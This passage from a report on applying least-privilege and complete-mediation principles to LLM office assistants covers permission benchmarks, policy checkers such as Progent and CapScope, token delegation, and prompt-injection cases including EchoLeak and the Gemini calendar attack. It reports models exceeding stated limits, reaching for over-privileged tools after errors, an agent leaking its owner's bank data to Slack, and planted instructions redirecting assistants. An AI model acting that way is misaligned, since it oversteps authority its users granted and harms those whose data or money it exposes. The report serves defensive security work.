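In the second part of the test, the model receives an assigned skill, the full guide with its limits, and a list of 56 or 62 tools. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4. They were much higher when a broader tool needed fewer details from the model (75.0 to 97.8%) or when the request was close to the guide's stated limit (71.1 to 96.0%). The scoring is strict because it counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privileged, even one no more powerful than the tools in the set.

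Even with that caveat, the results suggest that an administrator who writes "order only from approved suppliers" into an assistant's instructions should not rely on the model to comply. Li and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to enforce such limits.

The frontier models in Xu's experiment almost always picked a minimal grant, but Xu had told them to add the least authority. FORTIS left models to infer from ordinary descriptions that they should do this. The two tests differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that models can compare permissions fairly well but often do not unless prompted.

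### After a tool fails

Models also turn to powerful tools when ordinary ones stop working. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench to measure this. Parkinson and colleagues later used its 544 tasks to test privilege labels. In one illustration, a user asks a question about their calendar. A tool that only reads the calendar can answer it, but so can one that also has access to mail and files.

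During the test, the ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks: Qwen3-8B (64.9%), Llama 3.1 8B (55.9%), Qwen3.5-397B (33.3%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (31.8%), MiniMax-M2.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did so less often, and GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

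The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. When Parkinson and colleagues ran two small Qwen models without errors, the models used powerful tools in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. With errors, they turned to one too early in 56.6% and 63.4%. A company might therefore reduce the problem without changing the model, by having its software retry a failed call before reporting the error. For purchases, it would have to make sure that a retry could not place the same order twice.

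ToolPrivBench's main measure can make a model look more careful than it is. It doesn't count the use of a powerful tool once the model has tried each ordinary tool once, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues counted those cases too. They also tried telling the models to follow least privilege.

| Model | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished with ordinary tools only | Finished with ordinary tools only, with the instruction |
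|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 11.8% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 30.0% |

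Kimi K2.5 looks fairly careful in the first column, but it eventually used a powerful tool in 87.3% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but it also finished only about a fifth of its tasks by any means. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. An office worker might prefer a reported failure to an order placed through an administrator's account, although the office would still lack the supplies it needed.

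Llama's result shows how much the setup can matter. Its rate of early use was 12.9% here and 55.9% in the original study. In Parkinson and colleagues' runs, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist.

The instruction helped every model except Llama. It also advised the models to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before using anything more powerful. Since a retry always worked in this test, that advice may have mattered more than the principle. Adding the privilege labels to the instruction raised the share of tasks finished with ordinary tools for five models, but lowered it for Llama, GPT-5.2 and Claude, so a company should test the labels with its own model before relying on them.

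Training can also help if it targets this behavior. Yang and colleagues tried AgentAlign, which trains models to refuse harmful requests. It made Qwen2.5-7B refuse far more of them, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training on examples in which the model compares privileges and retries ordinary tools brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0%, with little effect on its general abilities.

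### Agents that share a computer

An assistant can also gain access that nobody decided to give it by sharing a resource with another assistant. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reported in October that Grok Bot had exposed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack. The leak happened after his agents shared one cloud computer. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, quotes a first-person account in which an agent "posted my personal bank balances into our company Slack".

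According to Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026), the agents share a persistent cloud computer with a browser, files and a command line. They are supposed to specialize. Michael Tsai's *Grok Bot* (2026) quotes the maker's announcement that its own staff often run several agents at once, one for each kind of work, such as expenses or managing an inbox.

Dividing the work in this way enforces least privilege only if the agents' access is divided too. A finance agent needs the bank account and a communications agent needs Slack. If each had only the access it needs, neither could read a bank balance and post it to colleagues. But when every agent can open the same files and use the same logged-in browser, each has the authority of the whole group, so connecting the bank to one agent in effect connects it to all of them.

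The principle of least common mechanism calls for less sharing of this kind, because anything agents share can carry information from one to another. On a shared computer, this could be a saved file or a browser still logged in to the bank. Information can leak without an attacker if one agent finds it and misjudges where it belongs.

Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of different people sharing one machine, whereas Mac's agents all worked for him. The principle still applies because the agents' output went to different audiences, and Mac's colleagues were not entitled to see his bank balance. A company that follows the principle should therefore separate agents by who will see their work, even when the agents have the same owner.

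In the office worker's case, the assistant that emails Ariel should not share files or a browser with one that handles the worker's personal finances. The drawback is that agents sometimes need information that other agents have found. Before ordering toner, for example, the assistant may need to check the department's budget. A finance agent with its own computer could tell it only whether $360 is available, without giving it access to the accounts.

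## Checking every action: where the check has to stand

Permissions that fit a task protect a company only if something checks each action against them. Complete mediation requires this check for every access to every object. In the toner case, a program outside the model must check each order before the purchasing service carries it out, and must be able to refuse it. Companies often rely on similar measures that don't meet all of these requirements.

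| Measure | When it acts | If the assistant orders toner a second time |
|---|---|---|
| Log | After the action | Someone may notice the extra order later |
| Consent screen shown once | Before the first action | The worker's earlier click covers the second order too |
| Instruction in the model's prompt | While the model chooses | The model may or may not follow it |
| Complete mediation | Before every action | A program compares the order with the rules and can refuse it |

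A log is still worth keeping because it helps the company find and return an order of unwanted toner, though the company cannot take back a leaked email. The instruction offers the least protection, since nothing blocks the action if the model ignores it. In the FORTIS tests, models often broke written limits they had been given.

### The reference monitor

James Anderson gave the classic description of such a checker in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor compares every access with a policy, and Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, list Anderson's three requirements for it:

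- **Always invoked.** No order can reach the purchasing service without passing the monitor.
- **Tamperproof.** The assistant cannot change the monitor or its rules. A rule file on a computer where the assistant can edit files does not qualify.
- **Small enough to verify.** A person can read the monitor's code and establish what it will do.

An LLM assistant makes the first requirement unusually hard to meet, because it can often reach the same object by several routes. It might place an order by calling a tool, running code it has written, or clicking through the supplier's website. A check on the tool covers only the first route.

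### Four places for a check

A company could try to put the $400 limit in the model's instructions, the assistant's software, the MCP server or the purchasing service. Different information is available in each place.

| Place | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The worker's request, the quote and all tool results | Whatever the assistant has not looked up |
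| Assistant's software | The request and every tool call it runs, with arguments | Orders that other people and assistants have placed |
| MCP server | Calls to its own tools, and the token behind them | The worker's request, and calls to other servers |
| Purchasing service | Every order from anyone, past orders, prices and budgets | The worker's request, unless someone passes on its limits |

The instructions can't really serve as a check, because the model that would apply them is what needs checking. The other three can all block an order, but an assistant or an attacker may be able to bypass them.

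| Route | Check in the assistant's software | Check in the MCP server | Check in the purchasing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant runs code that calls a second programming interface | Misses it, unless the software also controls network access | Misses it | Applies |
| The assistant uses the website in the worker's browser | Sees clicks at most | Misses it | Applies, but with the worker's own limits |
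| A sub-agent has its own connection | Misses it, unless the same software runs the sub-agent | Applies if the sub-agent uses that server | Applies |
| Someone copies the token to another computer | Misses it | Misses it if they call the service directly | Applies, but accepts the token unless it is tied to its rightful holder |

A check in the purchasing service is the hardest to bypass, because every order ends up there. However, the service has no record of what the worker asked for. The assistant's software has that record, but a check there is much easier to bypass.

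A company can deal with this mismatch in two ways. It can have the service enforce the limit, for example by putting the limit in the `authorization_details` field described earlier or by giving the assistant an account with a $400 limit. Or it can keep the token away from the assistant, as MiniScope does, and have the checker attach it only to calls that pass. A call that bypasses the checker then arrives without a token, and the service rejects it.

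Withholding the token does not help if the assistant can use a browser where the worker is logged in, because the login cookie works in place of the token. The company would also have to keep the assistant out of that browser.

These approaches work well together because the purchasing service can enforce rules that apply to everyone, such as approved suppliers, while a checker closer to the assistant enforces the limits of one task. Adding a checker to an existing assistant no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Narisetty and colleagues point to two research systems, Progent and FORGE, that enforce policies on assistants without changing their internal workings.

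### A policy for the toner order

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the name and arguments of each tool call with written rules. A policy for the office worker's request might look like this, in a simplified notation that is not Progent's own:

```
allow find_free_time  when week = next_week
allow create_event    when week = next_week and guests = [Ariel]
allow read_file       when file = review_agenda
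allow send_email      when to = [Ariel] and attachments = [review_agenda]
allow get_quote       when supplier = 4417
allow place_order     when supplier = 4417 and item = toner
                      and quantity = 1 and total < 400
deny everything else
```

Someone has already had to decide what the request means, because the policy specifies the supplier's account number, the agenda file and the number of packs, which the worker left out.

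Suppose the assistant tries to order one pack of toner from supplier 4417 for $360. The check runs as follows:

1. The software intercepts the call before it reaches the purchasing service.
2. It looks for rules about `place_order` and finds one.
3. It tests the four conditions against the call's arguments, and all of them hold.
4. It passes the call on, and the purchasing service places the order.

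Now suppose the quote contains a planted instruction, and the assistant tries to order ten packs for $3,600. The software finds the same rule, but the quantity and the total both break its conditions. No other rule allows the call, so the software returns a refusal to the assistant, and the purchasing service never receives the order. This happens even if the instruction has completely misled the model about how many packs the office needs.

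According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers reported that it cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo test and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test, Agent Security Bench.

#### Why the last line denies

The final line of the policy applies the principle of fail-safe defaults. The policy does not mention creating mail filters, so the assistant cannot create one, even if its tools allow it. If Google adds a new tool, the assistant cannot use it until someone writes a rule for it. This would prevent the problem described earlier, in which an assistant approved for drafting gains the ability to send when a tool is added.

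Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this default because people notice mistakes in the policy sooner. If the policy writer forgets to allow reading the agenda, the assistant fails and the worker complains. If the policy instead listed forbidden actions and the writer forgot about email filters, the assistant could create one that hides the supplier's messages, and nobody might notice for months.

The default regularly causes refusals that turn out to be unnecessary. If supplier 4417 is out of toner, the assistant cannot order from the next supplier on the company's list, even if that would be sensible.

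### Fixed rules and model judges

A company could instead use a second language model to check whether each order matches the worker's request. This model could detect things that the rules above cannot, such as an odd change of tone in the supplier's latest email. But to do so it has to read text from outsiders, and an instruction planted in that text can then influence it as well as the assistant.

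Defenses that depend on a model's judgment have a poor record. Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks tailored to each of twelve published defenses, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. Narisetty and colleagues recount that the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Repeated attempts also help an attacker, who can send an office a hundred emails at almost no cost. When Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, was tested on coding work, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

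A rule engine that only compares values is much easier to verify than a judge model, an example of Saltzer and Schroeder's economy of mechanism. An engineer can read the rule for `place_order`, see that it cannot allow an order of $400 or more, and test the engine with totals of $399.99 and $400. The limit holds whatever the supplier's email contains, because the engine never reads the email. A judge model can't be inspected this way, and a thousand correct answers would not rule out a wrong one on differently worded text.

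But the engineer would have verified only that the engine applies the policy, and the policy itself may be wrong. Progent can have a language model write the rules and, in its default configuration, revise them as tool results come in. The model might respond to the supplier's email by adding a rule that allows ten packs, and the engine would enforce it. Narisetty and colleagues recognize that a policy written by a model makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that people can verify the monitor. For purchases, it seems safer to let automatic revisions remove permissions but not add any.

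### Tokens as remembered checks

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to systematically update the remembered result of a check whenever authority changes. An access token is one such remembered result. Suppose an authorization server issues a one-hour token at 9:00, and the company withdraws the assistant's permission to order at 9:10. If the purchasing service only validates the token, it will keep accepting orders until 10:00. If the assistant got stuck in a loop and placed a $360 order every ten seconds, it could place 300 orders, worth $108,000, in those 50 minutes.

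Each time the software uses a refresh token to request a new access token, the authorization server can look up the current permissions and refuse the request. A withdrawn permission can therefore keep working only until the current access token expires. If nobody withdraws the permission, the lifetime of the refresh token limits how long the access lasts.

A service has several ways to shorten the delay:

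| What the service does | When a withdrawal takes effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the token alone | When the access token expires | Unwanted orders continue until then |
| Accepts only tokens that last five minutes | Within five minutes | The software has to request new tokens constantly |
| Asks the authorization server about every call | At the next call | Orders stop if that server is unavailable |
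| Receives a notice when someone withdraws a permission | Soon after the notice arrives | A lost notice leaves the old permission working |

Whether a service should check every request with the authorization server depends on the action. An assistant may look up free times many times a day, and it does little harm if it can keep doing so for 50 minutes after its access is revoked. An office orders toner rarely enough that the purchasing service can check every order. If the authorization server is unavailable, the purchasing service would refuse the order under fail-safe defaults, and the toner would arrive a day later.

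Withdrawing a permission works only if someone remembers to do it. When an employee leaves, an administrator may close the employee's account but overlook a refresh token that belongs to an assistant with its own identity. An "always allow" click also stays in force until someone revokes it, because the system stores the approval without an expiry date. A company can set an expiry date when it creates each token or stored approval, so that the assistant's requests are refused after that date even if nobody remembers to withdraw the permission.

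Withdrawing the assistant's access to mail, however quickly, stops it from reading more but does not erase what it has already copied into its notes or an index.

### Google's rule for 2027

Google's terms will soon require all AI agents that connect to Google Workspace to go through one kind of checkpoint, a Google MCP server. Google announced the Workspace AI Tools Addendum to its developer terms on November 24, 2026, together with the general release of its MCP servers. Under the central clause, as Al Smith quotes it, a tool that connects to Workspace "must use a Google MCP" if it "is or is driven by an AI Agent" or other software that uses an AI model. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027. The terms also forbid disguising an agent to avoid the rule, and Google can restrict a tool's access or suspend the developer's account for a violation.

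Several things fall outside the rule or may do so:

- **Software without AI.** A nightly backup or a fixed script can keep using the ordinary programming interfaces.
- **People.** Employees who use Gmail and Drive themselves are not affected, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail*.
- **Google's command-line tool.** Google offers this as a second managed route for agents, and Faisal reports that it satisfies the rule. The clause that Al Smith quotes mentions only MCP, so a developer who plans to use the command line should check how the Addendum defines its terms.

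Google also has an "internal-use exception", which it describes as a way for projects to request higher quotas on the ordinary interfaces without joining the paid tier. Nothing in that description exempts an internal assistant from the MCP rule.

#### What the checkpoint adds

Faisal reports that every request through the new routes gets a policy check and that agents must identify themselves with dedicated client IDs. Google's servers also keep audit logs. Google plans to add approvals that expire and controls for blocking outside agents from particular Gmail messages and Drive files. The blocking controls would be valuable because no ordinary Gmail scope can separate the supplier's quote from the rest of the mailbox. Blocking the payroll messages would still leave an agent with more access than allowing only the quote, but it would prevent some of the worst outcomes.

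On the same day, *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) introduced Agent Gateway, a Google Cloud product meant to bring together the security controls for a company's agents.

#### What can still go around it

Faisal describes direct access as being shut off for agents, but according to Al Smith, the ordinary interfaces will keep working for them, although this use will breach the terms and be subject to free-tier quotas. Parekh (2026) gives the same account of the quotas in *AI: Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents*.

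Those quotas would hardly slow down a thief who wanted a single worker's files, though they might hold back a company with thousands of users. Google's published limit for Drive is 325,000 units per minute for each user, and downloading a file uses 200. An agent that ignored the rule could download 1,625 of the worker's files every minute.

Google also has to know which software is an agent. Al Smith reports that, for now, classification starts with a checkbox that the developer ticks. This depends on the developer's honesty, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. An assistant that operates Gmail's website in the worker's browser does not call these interfaces, so the quotas do not apply to it.

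From February, Google's contract will require complete mediation, but its software will provide only part of it. This still helps a company with an honest developer, because its assistant's requests will pass through Google's checks. It offers less protection against a compromised assistant whose token also works on the ordinary interfaces.

The rule also affects companies that build their own checkers. The terms cover any "connector, proxy, command line interface, or third-party service", so a small program that passes an assistant's requests to Gmail would probably have to use Google's server too. A request can go through both checks, first the company's and then Google's. The company's program would apply the limit for this task, which involves only Ariel, and Google's server would catch mistakes in the company's program. Neither would check the toner order, which goes to a different vendor.

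According to Al Smith, the Addendum also requires developers to delete Workspace data when a user disconnects, and it lets Google limit their storage of certain derived data, including memory indexes, to 30 days. Under that limit, an assistant that remembers last year's supplier contracts would have to rebuild that memory regularly. Google's servers cannot check what a developer has stored elsewhere, so this protection again depends on the contract.

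The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported that business customers and developers complained the change could make agents harder to build. Some critics also fear that Google will use the checkpoint to favor its own assistant. Parekh notes that Google told the outlet its own agents follow the same rules. The 1975 principles require a checkpoint that nobody can avoid but don't specify who should own it, so they do not settle that dispute.

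### Permitted actions that do harm

Even a check that the assistant can't bypass can lack the information needed to judge whether an action is acceptable. For example, the policy above tests the recipient and attachment of the email to Ariel, but not the body, which is free text. The assistant could paste in another supplier's confidential prices, and the call would still satisfy every condition.

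A fixed rule cannot detect confidential prices in ordinary prose. The company could have software write the email body from a template ("Here is the agenda for our review"), with no text for the assistant to fill in. This works for sending an agenda but not for most of the email people want help with. Other systems track where each piece of information came from and keep text from confidential files out of messages to outsiders.

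The order has a similar weakness. The rule checks the total in the tool call, which the assistant supplied. If the purchasing service ignores that number and charges the supplier's current price, the company could pay $420 for an order the rule approved at $360. The limit is reliable only if the service never charges more than the amount in the call, or checks the actual price against the limit itself.

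Some harm involves no action that a checker could stop. A planted instruction might lead the assistant to tell the worker, wrongly, that the usual supplier has closed and a new one has taken over its contracts. The worker might then personally place the order with the new supplier, with full authority to do so. Narisetty and colleagues observe that checks on actions do not prevent such misleading text.

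#### Five orders of $390

Actions that are each acceptable can also add up to harm, as in the split purchase described earlier. Suppose the company lets its assistant place any toner order under $400 and budgets $1,000 a month for supplies. Five orders of $390 would each pass, although together they cost $1,950.

The checker needs a running total. If s is the amount already spent this month and a is the amount of the new order, the rule becomes:

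allow the order only if a < 400 and s + a ≤ 1,000.

The first two orders bring the total to $780. The third would bring it to $1,170, so the checker refuses it.

Assistants that share a budget need to share one running total. If each assistant's software keeps its own, two assistants can spend $780 each and together exceed the budget. The same can happen when one assistant hands work to sub-agents. The purchasing service, or a single checker that every order must pass, could keep the shared total. That total also has to be stored where the assistants cannot reset it.

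Even with a shared total, orders that arrive at the same moment can exceed the limit. Suppose $780 of a $1,000 limit is spent and two $200 orders arrive together. The checker looks up the total for each, finds $220 left and allows both, which brings spending to $1,180. To prevent this, the checker has to reserve the money as part of the check, so that only $20 is left when it checks the second order. If an approved order then fails, the checker releases the money.

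Totals are useful for more than money. A limit of 20 messages per task would let the assistant find the supplier's quote but make copying the whole mailbox slow and conspicuous. The first limit would be a guess, which a company could base on its logs of ordinary tasks. Each total also adds some code and stored data to the checker, which makes it slightly harder to verify, though a sum and a comparison are still far simpler than a model.

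### An attacker who knows the defense

Most tests of these checkers use a fixed set of attacks that existed before the defense. The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well on such tests. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent more fairly, with an attack designed against it. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security products on the same approach, so it had an interest in the outcome.

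They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight AgentDojo tasks in each of three kinds of work and combined them with all the planted instructions for that kind of work. The same model wrote and revised Progent's policies, though Progent's developers had used GPT-4o for this. The adaptive attack targeted the policy-writing model rather than the rule engine. It presented the harmful action as a routine part of the task so that the model would add a rule allowing it. The table shows averages over three runs.

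| Kind of work | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defense | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Workplace messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

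On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording, meant to reassure the policy model, also made the assistant less likely to obey. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. In banking the adaptive attack did better, and they dismiss the increase as within one standard deviation. But the increase is 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than either standard deviation (0.7 and 1.3). Three runs are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

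The results for office work are the most relevant to the toner request and the least encouraging. No attack succeeded there even without Progent, because the small model tended to answer the user's question and ignore the planted instruction. In one task, a calendar entry contained an instruction to email a security code to a stranger, but the model just listed the day's appointments. Progent therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, yet the share of completed tasks fell by half when it was used. Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A better policy-writing model might lead to fewer refusals, and writing the policy by hand would avoid most of the extra calls.

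The rule engine guarantees that no call gets through unless a rule allows it, and nothing in the experiment's results suggests that this failed. People actually want a guarantee that no harmful call gets through, but that held only most of the time. If the engine worked as designed, the successful attacks must have used calls that the policy allowed, either from the start or after the policy model had revised it.

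Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that uses only permitted actions in this experiment, but they name it as their next study. In the toner case, an attacker who could alter the supplier's quote would only have to change $360 to $399, and the order would still meet every condition in the policy.

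## Whose request it is: delegation and planted instructions

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that complete mediation requires "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". On a time-sharing machine, users proved who they were with a password, and a supervisor program recorded whose program was running at each moment. When a program tried to open a file, those records showed which user was accountable.

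Suppose the assistant uses an access token to place two toner orders with a purchasing service in one morning, the first because the worker asked for it and the second because of a sentence in the supplier's email. Both orders come from the same software with the same valid token. The service can establish that the worker once allowed this software to place orders, but not whether the worker wanted each order. Surapani and colleagues treat this as the difference between authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which determines whether the caller may do what it asks.

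### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) described this problem before language models existed, in a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file in which the compiler would save debugging information. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to its own directory, because it kept a file of usage statistics there.

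The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that saved debugging information was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. Blocking all writes to that directory would have stopped customers who had a legitimate reason to write there, and blocking writes only to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one to use.

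An assistant that reads a supplier's email is in a similar position:

| | Hardy's compiler | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Authority it holds | Writing in its own directory | Placing orders for the worker |
| Who lacks that authority | A customer | The supplier |
| What that party supplies | A file name | A sentence in an email |
| What the system checks | Whether the compiler may write to the file | Whether the token covers ordering |
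| Result | Lost billing records | An order nobody at the company wanted |

The assistant is harder to repair than Tymshare's compiler. Customers were entitled to give the compiler a file name, and it treated every name the same way, so a programmer could find the place in the code where it combined its own authority with the customer's. The supplier should only provide a price, but the model may treat any sentence in the email as an instruction, and no line of code determines which sentences it treats that way.

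Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that fulfills the user's request, whether or not a service would have allowed it. The second toner order meets this definition. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance, so the definition is more useful for judging an action afterwards than for blocking it.

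### Capabilities as a remedy

Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. But some programs needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file had already grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, which combine a reference with a permission, as discussed earlier.

Under Hardy's design, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each customer would pass the compiler another for the debugging output. A customer who could not write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass on. Typing the file's name would not let the compiler write to it, because a name would no longer carry any authority.

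A company could set up the office worker's request in the same way. Once the worker confirms the supplier, ordinary software would give the assistant one tool that orders toner from that supplier and another that emails Ariel. If the quote contained an instruction to send the payroll file to a stranger, the assistant could not carry it out, because it would have no capability to read the file or to email the stranger.

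This protection weakens when the assistant holds several capabilities at once. Suppose the worker asks it to get toner quotes from two suppliers, so it can read mail from both and write to both. The second supplier asks in its email to see the lowest competing offer. The assistant could copy the first supplier's price into its reply, using only capabilities the worker meant it to have.

Hardy's compiler would not make this mistake, because a programmer decided in advance which capability to use for which job. A model chooses while it works, after reading the second supplier's email. Capabilities therefore limit what a planted instruction can affect, but the model can still misuse any capability it holds.

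### Acting as the worker or for the worker

Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal "the unit of accountability", so the identity under which an assistant acts determines whom the records will hold responsible. A company has three main options:

| Identity in the request | Whose limits apply | What the purchasing log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's | The worker's | The worker ordered toner |
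| The assistant's own | The assistant's | The assistant ordered toner |
| Both, with the assistant acting for the worker | Either or both, as the service decides | The assistant ordered toner for the worker |

Having the assistant act under the worker's identity is easiest to set up, but the worker may be held responsible for an order they never saw. A dishonest worker could also blame the assistant for an order they placed themselves. OAuth tokens often identify the application as well as the user, which helps distinguish the assistant's orders from the worker's if the service records both.

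If the assistant has its own account, an administrator can shut it off without locking the worker out. But if a whole department shares the assistant, that account needs enough access to serve everyone. An employee who isn't allowed to see supplier contracts could then ask the assistant to summarize one. The document service would release the contract because it would check the assistant's permission, not the employee's, just as Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's permission to write to the billing file.

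If a request carries the identities of both the worker and the assistant, the service can allow only the operations that both may perform. These operations are W ∩ A, where W is the set the worker may perform and A is the set the assistant may perform. If reading contracts is in A but not in W, the service would refuse a worker's request to have the assistant read one.

An internet standard from 2020, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, provides a way to put both identities in a token:

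1. The assistant's software sends the authorization server a token that represents the worker and another that represents the assistant.
2. The server decides whether this assistant may act for this worker.
3. The server issues a new token that names the worker as the subject and the assistant as the actor.

The standard calls this delegation. It also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the worker and the service cannot tell the assistant from the worker. A company that wants its log to show which of them acted therefore has to check which kind of token its server issues.

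If the assistant hands the order to a sub-agent, another exchange can extend the record. The main contents of the resulting token might be:

```
{
  "sub": "worker",
  "aud": "purchasing-service",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field names the sub-agent making the call, and the inner one names the assistant that passed it the job. Under the standard, a service may base its decision on the worker and the current actor, but earlier actors are for information only. An investigator could therefore see that the office assistant was involved, but the purchasing service should not refuse the order for that reason.

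The supplier does not appear in this token, even if a sentence in the supplier's email caused the order. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and where each piece of information came from. A decision about the toner order needs both records. Token exchange supplies only the record of authority, so someone relying on a log based on it could hold the worker accountable for the supplier's instruction.

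### Passing less authority to sub-agents

Token exchange lets software request a narrower token for a sub-agent, but the authorization server decides what to issue, and the standard does not guarantee that permissions shrink at each step.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system for programming assistants that does enforce this. Before the assistant opens any file, a model uses the user's request and a list of file names to predict which permissions the task will need. Ordinary software stores these permissions as the upper limit for the task. When the main agent creates a sub-agent, it requests permissions for the sub-agent, and the software grants only those within the limit. The software then checks every call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

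The separation matters because one part of a task may need a permission that would be dangerous in another. In the toner case, the agent that reads the quote would not be allowed to place orders, and the agent that places the order would not need to open the mailbox. A single policy for the whole task would let either agent do both.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five programming tasks with instructions planted in five kinds of text. The planted action ran in 3 of 75 attempts with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with three alternatives, some of which used one policy for the whole task. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, and the alternatives completed 68 to 72. Programming tasks divide fairly neatly into running tests and editing files, but office work may not divide as well, since the agent that replies to a supplier usually has to read what the supplier wrote.

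Bouras and colleagues note that an instruction can still make the agent that reads it misuse any authority that agent was deliberately given. An agent may also be able to use another agent's authority by asking it to act. Ji and colleagues compare this to an attack on Android phones, in which an app without permission to see the phone's location gets the location through the system's settings app. The agent that reads the quote cannot order toner itself, but it might persuade the ordering agent to buy ten packs.

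### Two demonstrations from 2025

These problems affect widely used products. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a worker's mail, files and chats. An outsider could email the worker planted instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, information from the employer's internal documents could reach the outsider without the worker clicking on anything.

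Copilot could read whatever the worker could, and it processed outsiders' mail together with confidential files. Information could leave even if Copilot had no permission to send email, because the worker's software automatically loaded content from web addresses in Copilot's answer. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had not affected any customers.

In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that text in a calendar invitation could take control of Google's Gemini assistant when a user asked about their schedule. In their demonstrations, Gemini deleted calendar events and operated smart-home devices. Some of the actions ran only after the user had sent another, harmless message, so a log that linked each action to the latest message would have recorded those actions as the user's requests.

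This was possible because calendars accept invitations from outsiders and Gemini could use its authority over other services while processing them. Gemini doesn't need the power to delete events or switch on a boiler to read out a day's appointments. After learning of the problem in February, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of planted instructions. The confirmations can limit the damage even when detection fails. Google said it knew of no malicious use.

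Both companies closed the routes the researchers had found, but neither could stop its assistant from reading text from outsiders, because summarizing mail and invitations is much of what people use these assistants for.

### Tracking where information came from

Several newer defenses are built for assistants that will read hostile text, and they track what that text has influenced. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early form of this, controlling information after a program has received it, as "putting strings on information". ADEPT, a system of that time, recorded the classification of everything that went into a file and gave the file the highest level. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that such systems were rare and their mechanisms incomplete.

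#### CaMeL

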